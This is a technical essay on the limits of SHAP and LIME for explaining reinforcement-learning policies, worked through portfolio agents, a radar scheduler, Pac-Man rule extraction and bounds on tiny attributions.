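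Without published attributions, we can't compare their sizes with the range of the weights, but additivity gives a rough idea of the SHAP values. Suppose the explained output is the weight and the baseline output is close to an equal split. The 20 SHAP values for Apple's weight of 0.21 must then add up to about 0.043, an average of 0.002 each. Those for Adobe's weight of 0.16 must add up to about −0.007, an average of −0.0003. Individual values can be larger if positive and negative ones cancel, but a chart full of tiny values would be normal for this agent.

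The general ranking doesn't show how large the effects are either. In the usual software, a random forest's importances add up to 1, however little the forest's output varies. Some input always ranks first, even if the agent hardly responds to any of them.

The ranking of the four prices within each stock may not mean much. A stock's opening, high, low and closing prices on one day usually differ by a percent or two, while its price may change by tens of percent over a year. The four inputs therefore carry almost the same information, and a forest can favor one over another largely by chance. This could explain why Adobe's opening price ranks second out of 20 while its high price ranks last. The authors conclude that all four prices are worth keeping because the most important one varies between stocks, but near-duplicate inputs would produce the same pattern.

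### Whether SHAP and LIME agree

The paper doesn't compare the two methods directly, and its published results aren't enough for anyone else to do so. Apple's closing price leads the general ranking, and the paper singles it out in its SHAP charts, but it is missing from the five inputs that LIME lists for Apple's weight. These results don't necessarily conflict, because LIME describes one day and its list includes Apple's opening price, which is nearly the same as the closing price.

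Adding up the results by stock is more informative. The overall SHAP ranking, from most to least important, is Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. Sony is also the only stock that appears in neither LIME explanation, so the methods may agree that it matters least, although two states are very little evidence.

A proper comparison would apply both methods to the agent's own network, for the same portfolio weight and in the same states. Each LIME coefficient would then be multiplied by the difference between the input and its background average. This conversion for linear policies works here only if the policy is close to linear and LIME used the prices themselves. For example, if Visa's high price is 1.02, its background average is 0.85 and its coefficient is 0.1, the converted value is 0.1 × (1.02 − 0.85) = 0.017.

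The last step is to add up the four values for each stock. Suppose SHAP gives Visa's four prices 0.004, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.004, while LIME keeps only the high price and gives it 0.017 after conversion. The two methods disagree about all four inputs, but both totals are 0.017. If the totals still differ a lot, near-duplicate inputs are unlikely to be the cause, and the policy's curvature or a poor LIME fit becomes more plausible.

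### Fifty repeats of the same calculation

To test whether the SHAP values are stable, De-la-Rica-Escudero's group repeated the calculation for the forest with 50 random seeds. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which separates differences between inputs from differences between seeds. The variance between seeds was about $10^{-7}$, so close to zero that the model failed to converge. They concluded that their method is "consistent and robust".

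The variance looks reassuring, however, mainly because nobody compared it with the size of the attributions. Variance is in squared units, and portfolio weights are small. The standard deviation, the square root of $10^{-7}$, is about 0.0003. If the typical SHAP value is 0.002, as in the rough estimate for Apple, changing the seed shifts it by around 15%. If it is 0.0003, as in the estimate for Adobe, the shift is as large as the value itself.

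The repeats also couldn't show whether the forests misrepresent the agent, because 50 forests trained on the same data may share the same errors. The study didn't test whether changing the inputs changed the agent's portfolio weights. A simple test would be to replace all four Apple prices with their averages and run the network again on the 2017 data. Replacing only the closing price would be less informative, since the other three prices contain nearly all the same information.

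The authors nevertheless conclude that the methods gave "clear and detailed insights" into the agent's choices, and suggest that investors could use the explanations to manage risk. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) reports that SHAP ranked the spread on Treasury bills and recent volatility above short-term momentum, and interprets the low attributions for momentum as a sign that the agent had avoided overfitting to noise. That is possible, but the ranking alone doesn't show it, because an agent can also overfit to a Treasury spread.

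### Weights that must add up to one

De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues imagine an investor who notices that Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's weight in the portfolio. The investor remembers good news about Alibaba that lifted the whole technology sector, and finds the agent's behaviour reassuring. A simpler explanation may involve the agent reducing Alibaba's weight.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management*, whose framework the study appears to build on, define the action as a list of weights that add up to one, with cash as one of the assets. If the agent can't borrow or bet on falling prices, every weight also lies between 0 and 1. The weights then have the same form as a set of probabilities, as deepdow's *Softmax and Sparsemax*, part of the guide to a portfolio software library, points out. Designers can therefore use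 the softmax function to turn a score $z_i$ for each asset into a weight $w_i$, which responds to the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial z_i}=w_i(1-w_i),\qquad \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial z_j}=-w_iw_j .$$

The last formula gives the effect of another asset's score, which is always negative. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Financial Portfolio Management* (2024) describes a design in which a network scores each asset from that asset's own price history, and a softmax layer combines the scores. In this design, Alibaba's price affects Apple's weight through the softmax layer, even though it cannot affect Apple's score.

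Suppose all six assets have a score of 0, and a change in Alibaba's price lowers Alibaba's score to −1. If the background data contain only the state before the change, SHAP attributes the whole difference in each asset's weight to Alibaba's price.

| Asset | Weight before | Weight after | Attribution of Alibaba's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 0.167 | 0.069 | −0.098 |
| Each of the other five | 0.167 | 0.186 | +0.020 |
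| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Apple's weight rose because the agent sold Alibaba and had to put the money elsewhere, not because its assessment of Apple changed. Someone who looks only at Apple's weight sees that Alibaba's price contributed +0.020, which matches the paper's explanation.

The attributions for all six weights show this. Alibaba's price has a large negative attribution for Alibaba's weight and equal positive attributions for the other five. If the price had raised Apple's own score instead, Apple's weight would have gone up while the other five went down. Another check is to explain the difference between Apple's score and Visa's, as with two logits for the lunar lander. Alibaba's price gets an attribution of zero for this difference, while an input that changes the agent's preference between Apple and Visa gets a nonzero one.

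Six sets of attributions are a lot to read, and a signed average is useless because each input's values add up to zero. There is a more meaningful way to combine them if the question is about money. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) makes the point that attributions for the weights don't show whether the agent's decisions improve its performance, and carries them through to measures of performance with the chain rule. For the portfolio's return $R$ on a single day, before trading costs, this reduces to a sum:

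$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad \phi_j(R)=\sum_i r_i\,\phi_j(w_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the return of asset $i$ on that day and $\phi_j(w_i)$ is the attribution of input $j$ for its weight. If Alibaba falls by 2% and the other assets don't move, Alibaba's price gets (−0.098) × (−0.02), or about 0.2% of the portfolio's value. If all six assets have the same return, it gets zero, because moving money between them made no difference. The result depends on what the market did that day, so it explains an outcome and not the agent's choice.

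### How large an attribution of 0.01 is

Software for portfolio agents often restricts the weights much more than just requiring them to add up to one. *Portfolio Allocation*, a tutorial for the open-source trading library FinRL, describes an agent that divides a million dollars among the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. The agent gives each stock a score between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The following calculation is based on that description, not on de-la-Rica-Escudero's agent, whose exact conversion from scores to weights is unclear.

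A stock gets its highest possible weight when its score is 1 and the other 29 scores are 0. It gets its lowest when the scores are the other way round:

$$w_{\max}=\frac{e}{e+29}\approx 0.086,\qquad w_{\min}=\frac{1}{1+29e}\approx 0.013 .$$

However strongly the agent prefers one stock, it can put at most 8.6% of its money there. A stock's portfolio weight can vary by only about 0.073, so a SHAP value of 0.01 covers about a seventh of the range. The same value would look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1.

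The code listed in the tutorial doesn't match the description. It subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides the results by their sum, so the stock with the lowest score always gets nothing. If 29 stocks have a score of 0.500 and one has 0.501, that one gets 100% of the money, whereas a softmax would give it barely more than the rest. Attributions for the scores would be around 0.001 in both cases, so an engineer who explains the scores also needs to know how they are converted into portfolio weights.

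A user of TradeMaster, another open-source library, reported that its code applies softmax twice. Because the second softmax receives weights that already add up to one, it pushes them towards an equal split.

| Conversion for 30 stocks | Lowest weight | Highest weight | An attribution of 0.01 as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of scores between 0 and 1 | 0.013 | 0.086 | 14% |
| Softmax twice, with unrestricted scores | 0.032 | 0.086 | 18% |
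| Subtract the lowest score, divide by the sum | 0 | 1 | 1% |

The agent may use only a small part of its possible range, so two other references help. One is the equal split, here 1/30 or 0.033, which is the size of an ordinary holding. The other is the standard deviation of the weight over time, the measure Engelhardt's group used to compare motors. The table below assumes the softmax with scores between 0 and 1, and a standard deviation of 0.005 for the weight.

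| Attribution | Money moved, out of $1,000,000 | Share of the possible range | Share of an equal holding | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | 14% | 30% | 2 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | 1.4% | 3% | 0.2 |

An attribution of 0.01 is large by all of these measures. An attribution of 0.001 represents a small amount of money, but it is a fifth of the weight's standard deviation, and several inputs of that size could account for much of what the agent does. If the standard deviation were 0.0005, an attribution of 0.001 would be twice the standard deviation but still only 3% of an ordinary holding. The input would then be very important for explaining the agent's trades, even though those trades would hardly affect the investor.

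De-la-Rica-Escudero's agent has six portfolio weights, so an equal split is 0.167 each. The published weights are 0.21 and 0.16, and LIME's range for Adobe is 0.15 to 0.25. The paper describes 0.21 as the maximum for Apple. If that refers to the whole period, Apple's share of the portfolio was never more than about 4 percentage points above an equal share, which qualifies the paper's statement that the agent "significantly increased its allocation" when Apple did well. A softmax of six scores between 0 and 1 would keep every weight between 0.069 and 0.352. The published numbers fit that range, but they would also fit an agent with no such limits that happened to spread its money evenly.

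### An agent that always splits its money almost equally

Suppose the 30-stock agent keeps every weight within 0.0005 of 1/30, both in the recorded states and in the artificial states that SHAP creates. Each stock's baseline output is then about 0.033, and no SHAP value can exceed 0.001, because revealing an input cannot change a stock's average weight by more than that. LIME's slopes will also be tiny, provided the inputs have ordinary units and LIME's artificial states stay in the region where the weights are this close to 1/30.

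Dividing small SHAP values by the weights' standard deviation can bring them back to an ordinary size, and a forest's feature importances will still add up to 1. Both would produce a ranking that looks reliable, even for an agent whose largest adjustment is $500 per stock. Any such ranking should therefore be reported with the standard deviations and the baseline outputs.

An agent that learned nothing from its inputs could still earn a respectable return by splitting the portfolio equally among its assets. Aarnio (2025), in *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, calls the equal split "naive but hard-to-beat", and Liang and colleagues used a portfolio with constant equal weights as a benchmark.

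All the attributions vanish if the portfolio weights stay the same, even when those weights are unequal. An agent that always holds 50% in Apple and 10% in each of the other assets would get zeros, and its preference for Apple would show only in the baseline outputs.

A class project at Columbia University, which Ecosyste.ms lists as *deep-portfolio-management-reinforcement-learning*, had a similar problem. Amrouni, Moulin and Mizrahi trained a softmax agent on stock prices and found that it picked promising stocks but rarely changed its holdings afterwards. They described it as "training sensitive" but not "input state sensitive". They tried several remedies, including lowering the trading costs, which should have encouraged it to trade. Their reward also included a penalty proportional to the largest weight, which favours spreading the money evenly. They suspected that the output layer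 was part of the problem and considered replacing the softmax with a different function. Explaining the scores as well as the weights would help test that suspicion. If the differences between the scores respond to prices while the weights barely move, the softmax is suppressing the response. If those differences are constant too, a new output layer alone is unlikely to help.

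## A radar-scheduling agent and the limits of LIME's local model

In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) checked how closely LIME's linear models approximate a radar-scheduling agent. They also changed LIME's sampling because some of the agent's inputs depend on others.

### A radar with five targets

The radar divides each 2.5-second cycle between tracking up to five known targets and scanning for new ones. The agent observes 16 numbers: two position coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, and a penalty weight that rises when tracking takes up more than 90% of the cycle. The tracking cost measures the uncertainty in the radar's estimate of a target's position in the previous cycle.

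The agent's action is a vector of five dwell times, which are the seconds it spends on each target. The remaining time goes to scanning. Lu's group trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of the TD3 algorithm used for some of the simulated robots. LIME fits a separate linear model for each dwell time, giving up to 80 coefficients per state.

Tracking costs rise with distance because distant targets are harder to measure. Ordinary LIME adds random noise to each input separately, so some of its artificial states combine a nearby target with the cost of a distant one. The modified version, DL-LIME, avoids these mismatches.

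1. Run the trained agent and record the states it visits.
2. Train a neural network to predict the five tracking costs from the other 11 inputs.
3. To explain a state, add noise to those 11 inputs only.
4. Fill in the tracking costs with the network's predictions.
5. Query the policy on 10,000 such states and fit the weighted linear model to all 16 inputs.

This is a partial form of conditional replacement, since the costs now match the positions while the 11 other inputs still vary independently.

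| | Agent | LIME | DL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the actions | – | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Average utility when executed | 43,900 | 40,100 | 44,900 |
| Share of time slots with the best utility of the three | 48.57% | 11.20% | 40.23% |
| Run time per decision | – | 0.42 s | 1.70 s |

The utility rewards low tracking costs and a large scanned area. DL-LIME takes four times as long as LIME, but still less than one radar cycle.

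### Two checks that don't test the coefficients

The first row of the table compares actions. Every 500 time slots, Lu and colleagues fitted a local surrogate and compared its dwell times with the agent's. DL-LIME's error was 14% lower than LIME's, but the paper doesn't give a unit. If the errors are in seconds, both are very large, because a model that always predicted 1.25 seconds would never be off by more than 1.25 seconds. The paper's charts show DL-LIME's dwell times following the agent's quite closely, so the errors may be summed over the five targets. The average error per target would then be about 0.45 seconds for LIME and 0.39 for DL-LIME.

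To compare utility, they fitted a new surrogate in each of 50,000 time slots and had the radar carry out the surrogate's actions. LIME's actions yielded 9% less utility than the agent's, and DL-LIME's yielded 2% more. Because DL-LIME's surrogates did better than the agent, they must have acted differently from it, as the lander's logistic copy did. The utility measure leaves out the agent's penalty for spending too much time on tracking, so a surrogate could exceed that limit without being penalized.

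Neither check provides much evidence about the coefficients, because both use each surrogate only in the state for which LIME fitted it. A surrogate with 16 coefficients of zero and a constant equal to the agent's own dwell time would have zero error and exactly the same utility as the agent, but it would contain no information about the inputs.

Running a surrogate is a much better test if the same surrogate has to work in many states. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into regions and fits one linear model per action dimension in each region. It too measures the error of the actions and the return, but the models stay fixed while controlling the agent, so wrong slopes would lead to wrong actions as the state changes within a region.

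For LIME, the simplest test of the slopes is the weighted $R^2$, which compares the surrogate with the policy on the artificial states around the one being explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(f(s_k)-g(s_k))^2}{\sum_k w_k\,(f(s_k)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $g$ is the surrogate and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the policy's outputs. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, explain that 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means that the surrogate is no better than the best constant. According to its documentation, the LIME software returns this score with every explanation.

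$R^2$ is undefined when the policy gives the same output in every artificial state, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Depending on the software, the result may be 1, 0 or an error. It helps to report the range of the sampled outputs next to $R^2$.

Another measure of fit is the root mean squared error over the artificial states. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses it to show that a non-linear surrogate fits several classifiers more closely than LIME does. This error is in the units of the explained output, so it will be small for any output that hardly varies, even if the surrogate explains none of the variation.

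### Coordinates or tracking costs

At time slot 4,000 the radar was tracking Targets 2 and 3. For each target's dwell time, DL-LIME gave the most importance to that target's own tracking cost, but the other targets' costs also had considerable importance. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent weighs all the costs against one another, which is plausible because the targets compete for the same 2.5 seconds.

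DL-LIME could produce much the same pattern for an agent that ignores tracking costs, however. Suppose the agent gives a target 0.1 seconds per kilometre of distance and calculates the distance from the coordinates $x$ and $y$. Suppose also that the cost $c$ is always 3 times the distance. Then

$$0.1\sqrt{x^2+y^2}=\frac{c}{30}.$$

The linear model fits perfectly if the cost gets a coefficient of 1/30 and both coordinates get zero, which makes the coordinates look irrelevant even though they are the only inputs the agent uses. Ordinary LIME would vary the cost independently, which would show that it has no effect. The choice between marginal and conditional replacement involves the same trade-off, and DL-LIME's better scores don't establish which inputs this agent uses.

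### How an important input gets a small coefficient

A linear model can't represent a response that rises in both directions. Suppose a lander's thrust equals the absolute value of its tilt, $|\theta|$, and the lander is level. LIME samples tilts evenly around zero, and equal tilts to the left and right produce the same thrust, so the fitted coefficient for tilt is zero except for sampling noise.

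If the sampled tilts have a standard deviation of 0.05, the root mean squared error of this flat line is 0.03, which looks small for an engine whose thrust can reach 1. But $R^2$ is 0, which shows that the line explains none of the variation in thrust. At a tilt of 0.1 the same procedure gives a coefficient of about 0.95, so explaining a few nearby states would also reveal the problem.

LIME may also fail to vary an input. In the radar study, the state contains zeros in any slot without a tracked target, and ordinary LIME adds noise only to non-zero inputs. The coefficients for an empty slot are therefore zero, although a new target there would change the schedule.

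**Shrinkage.** By default LIME fits its model with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a single input, this multiplies the coefficient by

$$\frac{S}{S+\lambda},$$

where $S$ is the weighted sum of the input's squared deviations from its average. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, a standard deviation of 1 and the default penalty of 1, the factor is 0.9998. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, likewise found that the default penalty made no visible difference, while a penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients clearly towards zero.

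A small penalty can still have a large effect if the inputs are on a small scale. Lu's group used a penalty of 0.001 but divided every input by 10 million. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 5,000 m would then have a standard deviation of 0.0005. With 10,000 samples, $S$ would be 0.0025 and the coefficient would keep 71% of its size. An input with a standard deviation of 500 before the division would keep only 2%. These figures assume that the software applied the penalty to the divided inputs, as the paper's formula implies. Standardising the inputs first would remove the effect.

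The LIME software keeps at most 10 inputs in an explanation unless the user asks for more, so an explanation of the Ant robot with default settings leaves out at least 17 of its 27 inputs. When the limit is above six, the software ranks inputs by the size of the coefficient times the input's value in the current state. If the user switches off the sorting into bins, an input whose value is zero, such as the tilt of an upright pendulum, has a product of zero, and the software may leave it out even if its coefficient is large. If the software standardises the inputs first, this happens to inputs that are at their average.

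If the kernel width in LIME's distance weights is very small, almost all the weight is on the state being explained, and LIME has nothing to compare it with. On a wine dataset, Gaudel and colleagues found that a width of 0.1 gave every input a coefficient of zero. In the radar study the width is 2.5, while the radar's whole range of 20 km is only 0.002 after the division by 10 million. Taken literally, these settings give all the samples practically the same weight, so the explanation isn't very local.

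A moderate width can cancel one coefficient and leave the others intact. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed this with the function $10x_1-10x_2$ and eight other inputs that have no effect. At a width of 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second vanished, although the function depends equally strongly on both inputs.

The cause is the sorting into bins. Each coefficient compares samples in the same bin as the current state with samples outside that bin. Suppose an input's samples follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and its value in the current state is $\xi$. Weighting the samples with a kernel of width $\nu$ moves their average to

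$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\nu^2\mu+\sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If this average is in the middle of the bin, the samples above and below the bin balance. The input's average is then the same inside and outside the bin, so a linear function gets a coefficient of zero whatever its slope. For example, let $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\xi=0.4$. The bin runs from 0 to 0.674 and its middle is 0.337, so a kernel width of 0.43 makes the coefficient zero. The coefficient has the correct sign if the kernel is wider and the wrong sign if it is narrower.

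In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that this cancellation does not happen for linear functions with the software's default weights, which depend on how many inputs have left their bins, not on distance. But changing the number of bins can have the same effect. Suppose an input is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its current value is 1, and the function has a slope of $b$.

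| Number of bins | Bin containing 1 | Average inside the bin | Average of the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | $3.33b$ |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating the explanation with several kernel widths and bin counts would expose both kinds of cancellation. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend fairly large widths and consider the default satisfactory.

### An action that almost never flips

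Gaudel and colleagues avoid the problem of very narrow kernels by drawing the samples close to the state. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the true slopes. This doesn't help with a policy that always takes its preferred action, because such a policy is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose a warehouse robot brakes when its tilt exceeds 0.2 radians and otherwise drives on. The explained output is 1 if it brakes and 0 if it doesn't. The robot is level, and LIME draws 5,000 samples in which the tilt has a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is four standard deviations away, so the chance that a sample makes the robot brake is about 0.0000317. The expected number of flips is

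$$5{,}000\times 0.0000317\approx 0.16 ,$$

and the chance of no flips at all is $e^{-0.16}$, or about 85%. In those runs all 5,000 outputs are 0, and every input gets a coefficient of zero, including the tilt. In most of the other runs there is a single flip, which gives the tilt a coefficient of around 0.017 per radian.

| Standard deviation of the tilt | Average number of flips | Runs without any flip | Average coefficient of the tilt |
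|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 85% | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 114 | Practically none | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 793 | Practically none | 1.21 |

The table gives all samples equal weight. A kernel that favours nearby samples would make the coefficients even smaller, because the flips occur far from the current state.

Drawing more samples helps little. A 95% chance of seeing at least one flip requires about 95,000 samples, and the average coefficient is still 0.003. Wider perturbations work better, but they may move the other inputs into states the robot never encounters. Applying LIME to the difference between the two actions' logits may avoid the problem. If that difference is $40(\theta-0.2)$, LIME returns a slope of 40 at every tilt, even where the action never changes.

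The zeros are accurate in a narrow sense, since small changes in tilt around zero don't affect the action. An engineer who wants to know how far the tilt can change before the robot brakes needs a different method. *STACHE* (2025) searches outwards from a state for the region in which the action stays the same and for the smallest change that alters the action. It queries the policy directly and fits no surrogate. The method is for discrete states, so the engineer would have to divide the tilt into small steps.

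### One explanation per action in Pac-Man

For discrete actions, the LIME software explains only output number 1 by default. For the lunar lander, it would therefore explain the left-engine command, whichever command the agent chose. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) obtained an explanation for every available action and used these explanations to extract rules from DQN agents. The agents played six levels of Pac-Man and drove in five simulated traffic environments.

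1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Explain the choice of every available action in a selection of these states. Add up each input's importances, with separate totals for each action and for taking or avoiding it.
3. Learn if-then rules with RIPPER, a standard algorithm that builds each rule one condition at a time. RIPPER normally picks conditions by how well they separate the examples. Tappler's group multiplied that score by the LIME importance.
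4. Extend the rules by symmetry, for example by rotating a rule about going north to the other three directions.
5. Enforce each set of extended rules while the agent runs, and see whether the return rises.

The separate totals in step 2 prevent positive and negative importances from cancelling. Small importances are still a problem in step 3, because an input with an importance of zero gets a product of zero, however well it separates the examples. This may be less of a problem in Pac-Man than for the warehouse robot, because many of Pac-Man's inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a wall lies to the north, and LIME can reverse one in a single sample.

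One rule was not to go north when there is a wall to the north and the nearest food is in another direction. Enforcing the same rule for all four directions raised the return, so the agent had not fully learned it for the other three. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness like this, depending on the environment. Random changes to the agent's actions did so in at most 9% of tests. Randomly generated rules did better than the extended rules in three of the driving environments and worse in the other eight.

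Enforcing a combination of the successful rule sets raised the average return in all eleven environments.

| Environment | Original agent | Twice as much training | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The paper gives the largest improvement as 273%, although the averages for the fast highway imply about 303%. These gains are impressive, but they are weak evidence that the LIME importances are correct, because Tappler and colleagues supplied the symmetries themselves, kept only rules that had already raised the return, and didn't test the method without the importances.

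They also used the rules to investigate some reckless agents. In Pac-Man, eating a capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can safely catch them only during that time. Agents trained with PPO often chased ghosts that weren't scared and lost the game. On the small level, the ratio that measures how often ghosts appear in the rules was similar for DQN and PPO, at 0.82 and 0.78. For inputs that show whether a ghost is scared, it was 0.60 for DQN but only 0.21 for PPO. The PPO agents therefore seem to have made little use of these inputs, and the collisions support this. A more direct test would be to reverse the "scared" inputs during a chase and see whether the agent turns away.

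## What uniformly tiny attributions imply, and what they leave open

Suppose an engineer explains a policy with SHAP in 1,000 recorded states, and no input gets an attribution above 0.001 in any of them. The engineer has a good argument that the policy ignores its inputs. The SHAP values in each state add up to the explained output minus the baseline output, so an input that moved the output a lot on its own would get a large attribution in some state. Some policies do ignore their inputs. The agent in Gridworld-A always went north, and each of the A2C agents on Atari repeated a single action.

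Uniformly tiny attributions can also mean that the explanation failed. An agent can't land a spacecraft or hop on one leg without sensing anything, so if it does these things well and every attribution is tiny, the attributions must have missed something. In one tic-tac-toe example, SHAP gave zeros to all nine squares of the board because the explained output was the value function. When the explained output is a probability, a saturated softmax can also shrink every attribution.

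Neither argument is enough by itself. Additivity does prove something about the explained output, but it's weaker than "the policy ignores its inputs".

### The bound from additivity

Suppose a policy has $n$ inputs, and in state $s$ each has an attribution of at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. Then

$$|f(s)-v(\varnothing)|=\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i\Bigr|\le\sum_{i=1}^n|\phi_i|\le n\varepsilon .$$

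The output is therefore within $n\varepsilon$ of the baseline output. How much this says depends on the number of inputs.

| Policy | Inputs | Largest attribution | Largest possible distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Ant robot | 27 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Atari agent with four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels | 28,224 | 0.00001 | 0.28 |

The pixels' attributions are a hundred times smaller than the lander's, but they allow the probability of an action to move 35 times further from its baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, the Atari agent could take that action with probability 0.22 in one state and 0.78 in another without any pixel's attribution exceeding 0.00001 in magnitude. The lander's probability of taking an action can't differ by more than 0.016 between any two explained states.

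A chart rounded to two decimals shows 0.00 for any attribution smaller than 0.005 in magnitude. With 27 inputs, the output can therefore differ from the baseline by almost 0.135 even when every attribution appears as zero.

The bound holds for both marginal and conditional replacement. It also holds for KernelSHAP, even with poorly sampled subsets, because KernelSHAP constrains its values to have the correct sum. If $n\varepsilon$ is small in every explained state, the explained output is nearly constant over those states.

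But the engineer could have found this out from the recorded outputs, without SHAP. SHAP does add some information about the artificial states it creates. The gripper with two sensors that always agree had a torque of 0 in every recorded state, but marginal replacement gave the sensors attributions of −5 and 5. Tiny marginal attributions rule out that kind of hidden dependence, but not every kind.

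### Other states, other outputs and LIME

The bound covers only the states that the engineer explained. If a delivery vehicle brakes hard for pedestrians but no pedestrian appears in the recorded episodes, the probability of hard braking stays near zero, and so do all its attributions.

It also matters whether 0.001 is a maximum or an average. Many charts show the mean absolute SHAP value of each input. A mean of 0.001 over 1,000 states can come from an attribution of 1 in one state and 0 in the other 999, and that one state may be the emergency the engineer cares about.

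Tiny attributions for one output also leave open how much the inputs affect the other outputs. If an Atari agent with 18 actions never uses one of them, the attributions for that action's probability are all close to zero, even though the agent switches among the other 17.

An agent's actions can depend entirely on its inputs even when its action probabilities barely change. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the probability of the first varies between 0.498 and 0.502. If the agent always takes the more probable action, it switches whenever the first action's probability crosses 0.5, so attributions of 0.002 are enough to determine every action. If it samples its actions instead, it chooses each with a probability of about one half in every state, and the inputs hardly matter.

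LIME has no such bound, because nothing ties its coefficients to a baseline. The constant term $b_0$ can account for the whole output in every state. The warehouse robot from the radar section brakes when its tilt exceeds 0.2 radians. Suppose its tilt is 0 in half the recorded states, where it never brakes, and 0.4 in the other half, where it always does. With the same narrow perturbations as before, LIME usually gives the tilt a coefficient of zero in both halves. SHAP gives it −0.5 in the first half and +0.5 in the second, because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline of 0.5.

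### Effects that cancel

A policy can respond strongly to a feature whose SHAP value is zero, even if that value is computed exactly. Suppose a delivery robot has one obstacle sensor on the left and one on the right. The sensors are independent, and each detects an obstacle half the time. If neither sensor detects anything, the robot drives straight on with probability 1. If only one does, the robot steers to the free side, so the probability of driving straight on is 0. If both do, neither side is better, and the robot drives slowly straight on with probability 1/3.

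The baseline output is the average over the four combinations, $(1+0+0+\tfrac13)/4=\tfrac13$. Now take the state in which both sensors read 1. Knowing only the left reading leaves the right one open, so the average probability is $(0+\tfrac13)/2=\tfrac16$. By symmetry, knowing only the right reading also gives 1/6. Each sensor's attribution is

$$\phi=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\tfrac16-\tfrac13\bigr)+\bigl(\tfrac13-\tfrac16\bigr)\Bigr]=0 .$$

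Each sensor lowers the output by 1/6 when added first and raises it by 1/6 when added second. But if either sensor changed to 0, the probability of driving straight would drop from 1/3 to 0.

| Left sensor | Right sensor | P(straight on) | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of replacement values can't explain the zeros, because the sensors are independent and all four combinations occur. Sampling error can't either, because the values are exact. The zeros come from the Shapley formula itself, which always gives zero to an input that never changes the output, but can also give zero to an input that changes it every time.

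Looking at more states solves the problem here. Each sensor has a mean absolute value of $(\tfrac13+\tfrac13+0+0)/4=\tfrac16$ over the four states, which is not tiny.

SHAP can give every input an attribution of zero even when the policy depends on them. Suppose a robot leans forwards or backwards ($x_1=\pm1$) or sideways ($x_2=\pm1$), but never both at once, and the four leans are equally common in the recorded data. Its policy commands a correcting torque of $x_1x_2$, which is 0 in every recorded state. If only $x_1=1$ is known, SHAP fills in $x_2$ with 0 half the time and with 1 and −1 a quarter of the time each. This runs the policy on diagonal leans, but their torques of 1 and −1 cancel, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 for every other subset of known inputs, so both inputs get exactly zero in all four states. If somebody then pushes the robot diagonally, the torque changes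 to 1 or −1.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function for data that form a ring in two dimensions. The function's output on the ring clearly depends on the first input, but they used a linear program to choose its values outside the ring so that this input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. By additivity, the second input must then account for all the variation. This trick can therefore hide one input, but it can't make every attribution zero while the output varies over the data.

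Their remedy is to explain more states, and they give a simple recipe for creating them:

1. Put the recorded states in a table with one column per input.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every input keeps its range of values but loses its connection with the others.
3. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled states, with the shuffled table as the background data.
4. Average the absolute values for each input.

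In the leaning robot's shuffled table, on average a quarter of the states would be diagonal. At $(1,1)$ each input gets an attribution of $\tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-0)]=\tfrac12$, so the attributions now show the dependence.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an input's SHAP value is zero at every point the shuffling could produce if and only if the function doesn't depend on that input at any of those points. They prove a weaker result for small values. If a policy has $d$ inputs and an output between 0 and 1, and an input's absolute SHAP value averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the shuffled distribution, then some function that doesn't use that input has a mean squared difference from the policy of less than $d^2\varepsilon$.

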